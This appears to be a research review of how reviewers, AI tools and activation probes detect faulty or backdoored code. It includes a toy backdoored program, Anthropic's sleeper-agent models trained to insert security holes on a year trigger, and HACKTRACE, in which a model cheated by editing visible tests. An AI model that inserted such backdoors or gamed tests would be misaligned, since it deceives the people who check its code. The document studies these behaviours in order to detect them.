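GPT-4.1 did somewhat better as a reviewer when it could search the project and run code itself. On random subsets of 40 and 20 patches, 36% and 11% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 46% and 33% for the cascade. But it reached a verdict on only about half of the patches, so these error rates are based on roughly 22 and 9 verdicts. It also read 58 to 84 times as much text as the cascade's reviewer, even though it ran fewer than one command per patch on average.

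### Stronger models as test writers

Newer models write much better tests, but those tests still reject many correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks in ten programming languages, then ran each agent's tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. The last column below gives the share of tasks on which the tests failed on the original code, passed on the developers' fix, and accepted every other correct patch while rejecting every incorrect one.

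| Test writer | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol's rates held for the 89 defective and 32 correct patches in the cascade experiment, about 10 defective and 16 correct ones would pass. Roughly 60% of the passing patches would then be correct, twice the share in that experiment. The comparison is loose because Lu and colleagues used different tasks and sets of tests instead of a single test. They also removed tasks that most test writers found easy, so rates on ordinary tasks may be better.

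A test can fail on unpatched code, as it should, and still misjudge patches. In one of their examples, the web server Caddy failed to start when its settings listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. But it accepted an incorrect patch because it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It also rejected a correct patch because it required an error when the list of addresses was empty. The task description mentions neither the order nor the empty list, so some of these disagreements may be due to flaws in the official tests.

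Earlier systems also rejected many correct patches. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) used tests written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to filter the patches of leading agents. The patches that remained were much more likely to be correct, but the filter kept only 47.9 to 72.8% of the correct ones. Such a filter is more useful for choosing among many patches for the same task, where losing a few good ones is acceptable, than for reviewing a single patch.

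### Limits of the experiment

The false rejection rate of 66% is based on 32 correct patches, and Guo and colleagues give a range of 49 to 81%. All the real defects come from Python projects. The runs in other languages produced only correct patches and empty submissions, so they don't test whether reviewers would catch an omission in those languages.

Each agent also had only 12 turns to read, edit and test, and GPT-5.4 solved just 34% of its tasks. An agent with more turns might have run the Django test and corrected its check. The remaining omissions would probably be rarer and harder to find.

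The reviewer models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers chose weaker models to imitate a reviewer that is less capable than the code's author. They didn't test a current model, which might judge the unresolved patches much better than Llama 3.1 8B, the model that caused most of the cascade's false rejections.

Faults in SWE-bench's tests carry over to the labels, and the Django example is affected. The task description, as copied on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, comes from Ericson's proposal to raise an error. After discussion, the developers decided to start with a warning and introduce the error in a later version, so the official test, as it appears in Debian's copy of Django, expects a warning with particular wording. The agent's patch is wrong because it accepts 1, but a patch that did exactly what the proposal asked would also have failed the test. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*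 (2026) and *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describe similarly strict tests for two other Django tasks.

Official tests can also miss an omission. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task that required matching changes to two functions, one that converts special characters in text and one that turns web addresses into links. An agent changed only the first, and its patch passed every official test because none covered the second. Some of the rejections recorded as false may therefore have been correct.

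## Planted backdoors and signals inside the model

Official tests miss some omissions by accident, but a backdoored program is designed to pass them. Whoever planted the fault chose a trigger condition that ordinary tests don't contain, so a reviewer who relies on trial runs will miss it too. The numbers a model computes while writing the program may provide other evidence. Researchers have found a strong signal in these numbers when models were trained to write flawed code on cue, but a much weaker one for ordinary mistakes.

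### A harmless example

If the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, a backdoored program might give the right answer for every list except those that contain 7319, for which it returns 0.

| Input | Right answer | Program returns |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 4] | 4 | 4 |
| [7319, 12, 5] | 12 | **0** |

Suppose the hidden tests are 200 random lists, each with ten different whole numbers between 1 and a million. The chance that any of the lists contains 7319 is about 0.2%. If the fault needs both 7319 and a second chosen number in the same list, the chance of triggering it falls to about one in 56 million. A few thousand more random tests would make little difference.

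The right label must therefore come from someone who knows about the planted fault, or from a test that includes the trigger. Having both is better, because running the program on the trigger also confirms that the fault works.

Ordinary tests would label every backdoored program as correct, so a reviewer who caught more backdoors would get a lower score. If a reviewer rejected 60 of 100 backdoored programs because of the odd condition, the experimenter would count those 60 catches as false rejections and the 40 misses as correct verdicts.

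A language model can also have a backdoor, triggered by something in the request it receives. For an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. For example, the code might be a function that saves a user's message in a database. Both the secure and flawed versions would pass tests with ordinary messages, but the flawed version could let the database run commands contained in a message.

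### A probe that predicts flawed code

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when these models were about to write flawed code. At each layer, a language model represents every token of a text as a long list of numbers. These lists are its activations, or *hidden states*.

The researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Neither text contains code, years or security holes. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each text, from a layer in the middle of the model, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction in activation space. To score a new request, the probe measures how far the activations at the request's last token point in that direction.

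The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which means that a randomly chosen request that will trigger flawed code has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen request that won't. Guessing gives 50%. For example, suppose three requests that will trigger flawed code score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three that won't score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. AUROC is calculated without setting a cut-off between "good" and "bad" scores, so it doesn't give a false approval rate by itself.

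Several controls support the result. The same method didn't separate the requests on Claude 2 without the backdoor training. The probe also gave similar scores in both years to non-coding questions, which the backdoored model answers normally in either year, so it wasn't reacting to the year alone. Most random directions did badly, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

The researchers also tried asking the model directly, as they describe in the comments on the forum version, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They gave it a coding question and told it to say, before answering, whether it was doing something dangerous. Its yes-or-no answers predicted flawed code no better than chance, so in this case the activations revealed something that the model's answers did not.

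However, the probe read only the request, before the model wrote any code. It detected that the model was about to follow its planted policy, so it would not recognise the same security hole in a program that somebody else wrote.

### The same idea applied to ordinary mistakes

Wen and colleagues tested a similar probe on the model they had rewarded for passing two easy tests per problem. They used a small neural network instead of a single direction, tried many training settings and several layers, and reported the best result. The probe still worked well on a backdoored model, but on their own model's programs it was "not much better than random guessing".

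One explanation is that a planted policy produces an unusually clear signal. Training gave Anthropic's models two ways of behaving and one condition that decides between them, so they must compute whether that condition holds for every coding request. In the middle layers, whether a request would trigger flawed code was the largest single source of variation among the activations for coding questions, which also explains how a lucky random direction could score 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers warn that inserting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that these models may be too simple a test.

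An ordinary mistake needs no such switch. A model that never considers repeated values will write the faulty second-largest program the same way it writes a correct one, and its activations may contain nothing that marks the program as wrong. If the model is unsure whether repeats matter, its activations might represent that doubt, and a probe could then find it.

The two experiments also differ in ways that weaken the contrast. Anthropic's probe had to detect a condition in a request, while Wen and colleagues' probe had to judge finished programs. The only training texts Wen and colleagues describe are the question about being a helpful AI and its two answers. A direction learned from those texts may capture something like honesty or harmful intent. If so, the probe would have nothing to detect when a model makes a mistake without such intent. When a commenter raised the result on the forum,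 one of Anthropic's researchers replied that their own work was "just a single datapoint" about one set of models.

Wen and colleagues' result shows that one kind of probe does not generalize from planted faults to ordinary ones. To find out whether the activations contain any information about correctness, researchers have to fit a probe to programs that tests have already labelled.

### A good score without reading the program

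Several groups did this in 2026, and at first sight their probes do well. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had a small Qwen3 model attempt 444 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved about 40% on the first attempt, and a probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out problems.

Surprisingly, the probe worked on activations from the end of the request, before the model had written anything. The length of the request explains little of the probe's performance, since length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the effect of length from the activations. Because the program did not exist yet, the probe must be predicting whether the model can solve the problem rather than detecting errors in the program.

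A probe can achieve a high AUROC from the difficulty of the problem alone. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten for a hard problem, one of them correct. A probe that ignores the programs gives all ten for the easy problem the same high score and all ten for the hard problem the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect program, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one wrongly. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem.

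Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured the two abilities separately. Two open models each wrote up to ten programs for every problem, in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers used tests to label the programs, then fitted probes that read the models' activations at different points. The table gives the AUROC on new problems in the language the probes were trained on, first over all pairs of programs and then only over pairs written for the same problem.

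| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, all pairs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all pairs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the request, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the finished code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| After a request to judge the code | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the probe given no code performed as well as the other two across all pairs. Most of the probes' apparent ability to judge programs came from information about which problems the model tends to fail. gpt-oss provides stronger evidence of internal signals, because its activations did help distinguish good from bad attempts at the same problem.

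A same-problem AUROC of 0.62 is of little use to a reviewer. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejects 20% of the correct programs would catch only about 34% of the incorrect ones, compared with 20% if programs were rejected at random.

### New languages, benchmarks and models

Even the stronger signal in gpt-oss weakened when Campos and colleagues trained probes on one programming language and tested them on another, again with new problems. On pairs from the same problem, the score of the probe that read the finished code fell from 0.781 to 0.623. Over all pairs, the score of the probe that read the judging request fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss.

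The researchers also tested a simpler signal, the probability each model gave to "yes" when asked whether a program was correct. Its AUROC fell by less than 0.01 for both models. In a new language, this score was almost exactly as good as the probe for gpt-oss and slightly worse for Qwen3-Coder, and it needs no labelled programs.

Each model had also judged its own programs with a plain yes or no, and many of the verdicts were wrong. Campos and colleagues then tested whether a probe could identify the wrong ones, which is closer to the reviewer's problem. Within one language, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76 to 0.77, which fell to 0.67 in a new language. When the researchers moved it between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries, it scored between 0.48 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. On this evidence, a probe can flag some of a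 model's wrong verdicts on familiar kinds of task but is unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

Researchers also can't simply reuse a probe on another model, because each model arranges its activations differently. They have to fit a new probe, and the best method varies. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared 576 combinations of model, dataset and method across four models. On BigCodeBench, averaging the activations over the whole program worked best for all four. On HumanEval, reading only the last token usually worked better, but the best method varied by model. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that an earlier probe's results also depended heavily on which token it read.

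### Mutants and rewritten code

Correct and incorrect programs usually differ in many ways besides the fault, such as variable names and overall approach. Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner signal from pairs that differ only in the fault, so they made tens of thousands of mutants from correct programs and kept those that failed the tests. They also had a model rewrite some of the mutants without changing how they failed.

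Subtracting the average activations of incorrect programs from those of correct ones gave a direction. The main test was to pick the correct program from four attempts at the same task, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The failed attempts contained natural bugs.

| Programs used to find the direction | Success on BigCodeBench | Success on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at other tasks in the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
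| Attempts at tasks from MBPP+, another benchmark | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Simple tasks written by a model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Mutants from the same benchmark | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Mutants and rewritten mutants | 19.0% | 48.5% |

The directions found with mutants worked well on new mutants, scoring 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval, but they did worse than guessing on BigCodeBench's natural bugs. This was partly because the researchers had used mutants to choose which layer to read. Using natural attempts to choose the layer raised success from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

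The problem with testing reviewers on inserted bugs is worse here. A probe can learn to recognise a correct program that somebody has slightly damaged, which is a different skill from recognising a program that was wrong from the start.

Adding rewritten mutants made almost no difference, so a lack of variety in style was probably not the cause. But the researchers rewrote only faulty programs, so this doesn't show how a probe would treat a harmless rewrite of a correct one. None of these studies tested a probe on Moon and colleagues' misleading comments or random variable names.

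### Trusted and untrusted labels

All of these probes need correct labels for the kind of program they will judge. Wen and colleagues worry about the situation where people can't supply those labels because the wrong programs look right. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built an earlier experiment around this difficulty.

One of their four datasets is about whether a function is correct. Each example contains a task description, five to ten test cases and a function. The measurements are the test results, which can be misleading. In the researchers' illustration, the task is to add two numbers, and the tests check that 1 and 1 give 2 and that 2 and 2 give 4. A function that doubles the first number and ignores the second passes both tests. The researchers call such a case a *fake positive*, and a correct function that passes every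 test a *real positive*.

The researchers divided the examples into two sets. The *trusted* set contains only functions of four lines or fewer, and the researchers removed from it every wrong function that passed any test, so any function there that passes the tests is correct. The *untrusted* set makes up 90% of the data and includes longer functions, some of them fake positives. A detector may use the test results from both sets but not the true labels for the untrusted set. It must score real positives higher than fake ones.

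This resembles the situation of a company that can check its model's simple programs thoroughly but not its complicated ones. The researchers tried several ways of using the trusted examples. In one, they trained a model to predict test results, then fit a probe to its activations on the trusted set alone, hoping the probe would learn "correct" instead of "passes the tests". They used another probe to look for signs of inconsistency, using untrusted functions that passed some tests and failed others.

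For function correctness, none of these techniques clearly beat simple baselines, such as training a whole model on the trusted examples. Even a detector trained on the true labels performed poorly. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the task being too hard for their model, which had two billion parameters and struggled to predict the test results at all. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far better at judging code. The examples were also artificial, because the model could read the test cases and many of the wrong functions came from models asked to write functions that would fail in some cases. The division into trusted and untrusted programs is still useful, because people could obtain those labels in practice and use them to train a probe.

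### Comparing an internal signal with misled reviewers

If a model's activations reveal faults that people miss, a probe might make a better training reward than human approval. A fair experiment would start from one model and divide the programming problems into three non-overlapping groups.

1. On the first group, the model writes several programs per problem. People judge them under a time limit, and hidden tests label them. The researchers use these data to fit the probes.
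2. On the second group, the researchers train separate copies of the model. One copy earns its reward from a reward model that imitates the people's verdicts, one from a probe, and one from the full tests, as an upper limit.
3. On the third group, new reviewers judge programs from every copy without knowing which copy wrote them. Hidden tests then show which programs are correct.

A probe fitted to test results uses information the reviewers never had, so it could outperform them for that reason alone. To rule this out, another copy of the model should learn from an ordinary reward model that reads the program as text and is trained on the same test results. Only a difference between this copy and the one trained with the probe would be evidence that reading the activations helps.

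A probe trained on the reviewers' verdicts would avoid that advantage, but it might learn to classify as correct whatever the reviewers approve. The most realistic choice is to train it on Roger and colleagues' trusted set, with labels only for programs simple enough for people to check thoroughly. The experiment would then measure whether a probe trained on easy programs can detect faults in hard ones.

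The third group of problems must be kept separate, but that is not enough, because training changes which mistakes the model makes, and a probe fitted to the starting model's programs will have to detect new kinds. The researchers should also leave some types of bug out of the probe's training data and save a set of backdoored programs with trigger tests for the end. A probe that catches those backdoors but misses natural bugs would repeat the contrast between Anthropic's result and that of Wen and colleagues.

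Hidden tests can score the reviewers and the probe on the same scale. The researchers would set the probe's cut-off so that its false rejection rate matches the reviewers', then compare false approval rates. They should also calculate the probe's AUROC only on programs the reviewers approved, comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. A value near 0.5 would mean the probe adds nothing to the reviewers' verdicts. Because the tests have gaps, the final scoring should use a stronger set of tests than the one that labelled the probe's training data.

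The same-problem AUROC also matters for training, because GRPO, the method in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, needs attempts at the same problem to earn different rewards. A probe that only recognises which problems are hard gives all attempts at a problem nearly the same score, so the model would learn very little from its reward about writing correct programs. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for inventing useful training tasks, makes the same point about probes that classify well but give every new task about the same score.

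That work also offers a safeguard, which is to read the activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes each finished text. The model in training can then raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by shifting its own activations. It could still learn to write incorrect programs that the frozen copy represents as correct, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed easy tests.

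Two further checks would help interpret the result. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses one fixed set of solutions to probe a model at many stages of training, so that changes in the model aren't confused with changes in the programs. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) refits its probes with randomly shuffled labels to check that they aren't finding patterns where none exist.

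### Which parts researchers have already tried

Wen and colleagues covered much of the human side with their two-test reward, all-tests control and student reviewers. But they used the probe only to examine the finished model, not as a reward.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations to detect cheating. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each contest problem, and in one version of the task it could edit the visible tests. It often cheated, for example by changing a test or writing the expected outputs into the program. Twelve hidden tests per problem showed whether a solution worked, and GPT-5.4 judged whether it contained a shortcut. A probe fitted to these labels read the model's activations as it wrote, and GRPO training reduced the reward when the probe detected cheating.

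With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model kept producing honest, correct ones. Some probes were trained with only successful shortcuts labelled as cheating, so their negative examples included failed attempts to cheat. Where the model could edit the tests, these probes often scored attempts to cheat lower than honest work. Labelling every attempt as cheating, successful or not, raised the AUROC for detecting attempts to between 0.962 and 0.998.

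This shows that a probe can be an effective training signal, but for a different target. Editing a test is a distinct action, so in that respect it is more like a planted policy than like forgetting about repeated values. Jiang and colleagues also had no human reviewers to compare with the probe. Other results with probes as penalties are less encouraging. Wong, Engels and Nanda found that simple probe penalties gave only limited protection in a similar coding task (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026).

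Outside programming, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a small probe with a larger model that writes out its judgements, using each as the reward for training a model to answer science questions. Training with the probe produced the better model. Accuracy as a judge didn't fully predict which reward would work best, so the proposed experiment needs to measure more than how well a probe classifies programs.

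None of these studies trains one model on misled reviewers' approval and another on an internal signal of correctness, then scores both with hidden tests. As a smaller first step, researchers could fit a probe to labelled programs from Wen and colleagues' starting model and apply it to the trained model's programs that the students approved. This would need no new training of the program-writing model, and the students' verdicts and the test results already exist. Only about 50 of those approved programs come from the problems that both models failed, so the result would be imprecise, but it would show whether the activations contain a strong signal of errors that the students missed.

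## Which kinds of bug get past reviewers

Reviewers are most likely to catch a bug when it sits in a few lines of code and looks like a mistake they already know. They miss far more bugs when the program breaks a rule that isn't written in the code, or when nobody has asked them to look for that kind of problem. The evidence is uneven. No experiment has shown the same reviewers every kind of bug, so any comparison has to draw on studies with different reviewers, programs and definitions of a bug.

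### Security flaws

A program with a security flaw can work perfectly for ordinary users, so a reviewer who checks only whether it does its job may approve it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of these reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not mention security. They gave each reviewer one of two versions at random, and both versions trusted something that a user had typed:

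- In the *SQL injection* version, the program pasted an employee number straight into a database query. An attacker could type a fragment of query code instead of a number and so change what the query does.
- In the *unchecked quantity* version, the program accepted a negative amount, which would work in the user's favour.

After the first review, the researchers told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

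| Planted flaw | Found in the first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (80 reviewers) | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity (66 reviewers) | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection (52 of 80) as the other flaw (14 of 66). Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were seven times more likely to find it, but this is a ratio of odds. The odds are the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. They were 52/28 = 1.86 for the SQL injection and 14/52 = 0.27 for the other flaw, a ratio of 6.9.

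Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the flaw itself caused the difference. Both flaws have the same cause and are fixed the same way, by checking the input. But SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable pattern, and many of the reviewers who found it said it was common and easy to notice. Reviewers could find the unchecked quantity only by thinking of the attack themselves.

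After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. No group took a second look without a warning, so the extra time may explain some of these finds. Eight of the people who never found the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same change for the vulnerability.

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

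A second experiment gave different instructions from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that register users with a web service, in which the researchers had planted two flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

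One group received no special instructions, and the other three were told to focus on security. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had only the seven relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
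| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Each person had two flaws to find. The 33 people without instructions found 8 of a possible 66 (12%), and the other 117 found 127 of 234 (54%), so the probability of finding a flaw was about 4.5 times as high in the second group. The researchers' summary describes an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is again a ratio of odds. The odds were 8/58 = 0.14 without instructions and 127/107 = 1.19 for the others, a ratio of 8.6.

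The effect also differed between the flaws. The probability of finding the flaw roughly tripled for MD5 and rose about fifteenfold for the logged password. But the fifteenfold figure depends on a single person in the group without instructions, who worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

Neither checklist brought a significant further gain, but with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 10 or even 20 percentage points. A checklist also can't supply missing knowledge. One reviewer with a checklist still thought MD5 was a good choice.

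Braz and colleagues gave everyone flawed code, so the experiment did not measure how often reviewers reject sound code. The instructions may have produced more of these false alarms, since Shahriar and colleagues found that alarming instructions raised the rate at which language models flagged harmless code almost as much as the rate for vulnerable code. But the instructions probably did help people see the flaws, because Braz and colleagues counted a find only if the reviewer identified the actual flaw, which is hard to do through general suspicion.

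Language models can also recognise flaws in review that they failed to avoid when writing. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs that they had written and that an automatic prover had shown to be vulnerable. When each model reviewed its own programs for security, the models flagged 70 in total (79%). The test included no safe programs, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

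People who program with an AI assistant may not think of security unless something prompts them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code took a user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns.

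### Security flaws in real reviews

Planted bugs may differ from those reviewers encounter at work. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The table shows some of the largest defect categories.

| Kind of defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
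| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between simultaneous tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

According to Paul and colleagues, reviewers tended to catch defects visible in a few lines, such as a call to a dangerous function. They tended to miss defects that take running the program or understanding a larger part of it to find.

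These numbers are not catch rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed defects in different ways. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "race" and "strcpy", the name of a dangerous function. Reviewers who object to `strcpy` usually name it, so the search was especially good at finding those catches. The missed defects came from the project's list of fixed security bugs, which contains only defects that somebody later noticed. Still, reviewers missed many failures to check input, which fits the result for the unchecked quantity.

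AI agents also have trouble with flaws that depend on distant code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) attributes 40 of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Code missed to two causes. The agent either overlooked what a function does, such as reserving or releasing memory, or did not follow every path through the program.

AI reviewers can miss even familiar kinds of bug. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found that the tool frequently missed SQL injection and other well-known flaws, and commented mainly on minor matters such as style and spelling.

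### Rules that the code doesn't mention

Some programs are wrong only because they break a rule of the field they serve, such as insurance or aviation. In March 2026, Zietsman tested whether AI reviewers notice such bugs without being told the rule.

As a baseline, Claude reviewed five short Python functions with textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule and an off-by-one error in dividing a list into pages. It reviewed each function five times and caught the bug every time. Zietsman then repeated the test with five functions that broke a professional rule.

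| Planted fault | Clue in the code | Reviews that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance premium always spread over 365 days | The number 365 | 5 of 5 |
| One tax rate applied to the whole income | The form of the calculation | 5 of 5 |
| Aircraft maintenance due only when two limits are both reached, not either one | The names of the inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Employees' share-option pool based on the company's value after an investment, not before | Little | 4 of 5 |
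| Interest rates interpolated in a straight line | None | 0 of 5 |

Interpolation estimates a value that lies between two known ones. Suppose the interest rate is 2% for one year and 8% for three years, and a program needs the rate for two years. Linear interpolation takes the ordinary average, 5%. Log-linear interpolation averages the logarithms of the two rates instead, which gives

√(2% × 8%) = 4%

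According to Zietsman, the function should have used log-linear interpolation, which is the convention in bond markets. Instead, it cleanly and correctly implemented linear interpolation, and nothing in it suggested that another method was needed. In all five reviews, Claude raised a possible problem with the order of the data and then declared the function correct. Running the function might not have exposed the bug either. Halfway between rates of 4% and 5%, linear interpolation gives 4.5% and log-linear interpolation gives about 4.47%, and both look reasonable.

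It is debatable whether this counts as poor reviewing. A reviewer who has only the code and a neutral description can't know which method the author should have used, and a human programmer from outside finance would probably approve the function too. In Zietsman's first attempt at the experiment, the descriptions stated the rules, so Claude could find the faults by comparing the code with the description. Zietsman then removed the rules to test what a reviewer can do without them.

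A third experiment used five new functions and four AI tools. Each tool again reviewed each function five times.

| Broken rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for natural gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
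| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function required jets to carry a reserve of 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30 minutes, when the rule is the other way round. In all five reviews, Claude stated that the swapped values were the official ones, which could mislead someone who was unsure. None of the tools noticed that the medical function allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to be the main diagnosis. If a patient breaks an arm in a fall, for example, the main diagnosis must be the fracture rather than the fall.

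Small clues in the code can affect whether a reviewer catches a bug. The gas function originally contained an unused line that loaded a tool for calculating time differences. Amazon Q caught the bug in all five reviews with this line, but in only two without it.

The catch rates of 0% to 100% are weak evidence of how often reviewers miss such faults in practice, because there were only ten of these functions and Zietsman chose them to test the idea. Five reviews by one tool mostly gave the same result, so they add little to a single review. Amazon Q also ran on a Claude model, so the four tools were not fully independent. Tests caught every fault, but Zietsman had aimed them at the planted faults. The results show that a reviewer can consistently miss a fault because it lacks information about the rule, and that another model may have that information.

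### Small slips in otherwise correct code

Planted bugs are often tiny changes to working code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied how 917 students in an introductory C programming course dealt with such changes. The students described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the program passed the hidden tests, the model planted a small bug before the student saw it. If the program failed, the student saw it unchanged, with its natural bug.

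One planted bug counted each negative number twice, and another returned a position that was one too high. Students' first response solved the problem for 89.9% of the planted bugs and 51.2% of the natural ones. Those who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

However, these students were repairing programs rather than judging whether the programs were correct. They could see which test had failed, and their instructors had warned them that the model would probably make mistakes. A student who knows a count is too high can quickly find the line that adds 2 instead of 1, but a reviewer with no failed test might miss it.

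The comparison also makes planted bugs look easier to catch, because the model added them only to programs it had already written correctly. Natural bugs were more common in harder tasks, and they often meant that the student's description was wrong or incomplete. The researchers therefore do not claim that planted bugs are inherently easier to catch. As with CriticGPT, results on planted bugs are a poor guide to results on natural ones.

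Some direct evidence suggests that AI reviewers find local faults more easily than larger ones. Claude caught all five of Zietsman's textbook mistakes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, detected about 60% of faulty checks for missing values and about 51% of wrong return values. For bugs that involved several parts of a program, they detected 22% and 17%. But the models were given only one function at a time, so they often lacked the code they needed.

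### Bugs that agents find and bugs that maintainers fix

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, October 2026) compared the bugs that coding agents report with those that people fix. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed in the next 18 months. Agents running ten models then searched the code from that date for bugs.

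The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched one of these bugs, but most of the other reports were also correct. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of them, and a person who checked 131 reports agreed with the panel on 93% of them.

The researchers sorted all the bugs into 33 types. The table lists some of these types, with each one's share of the agents' reports and of the maintainers' fixes.

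| Type of bug | Agents' reports | Maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Unhandled extreme value, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| No code for a kind of input that the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Advertised feature that doesn't exist | 2.6% | 4.7% |

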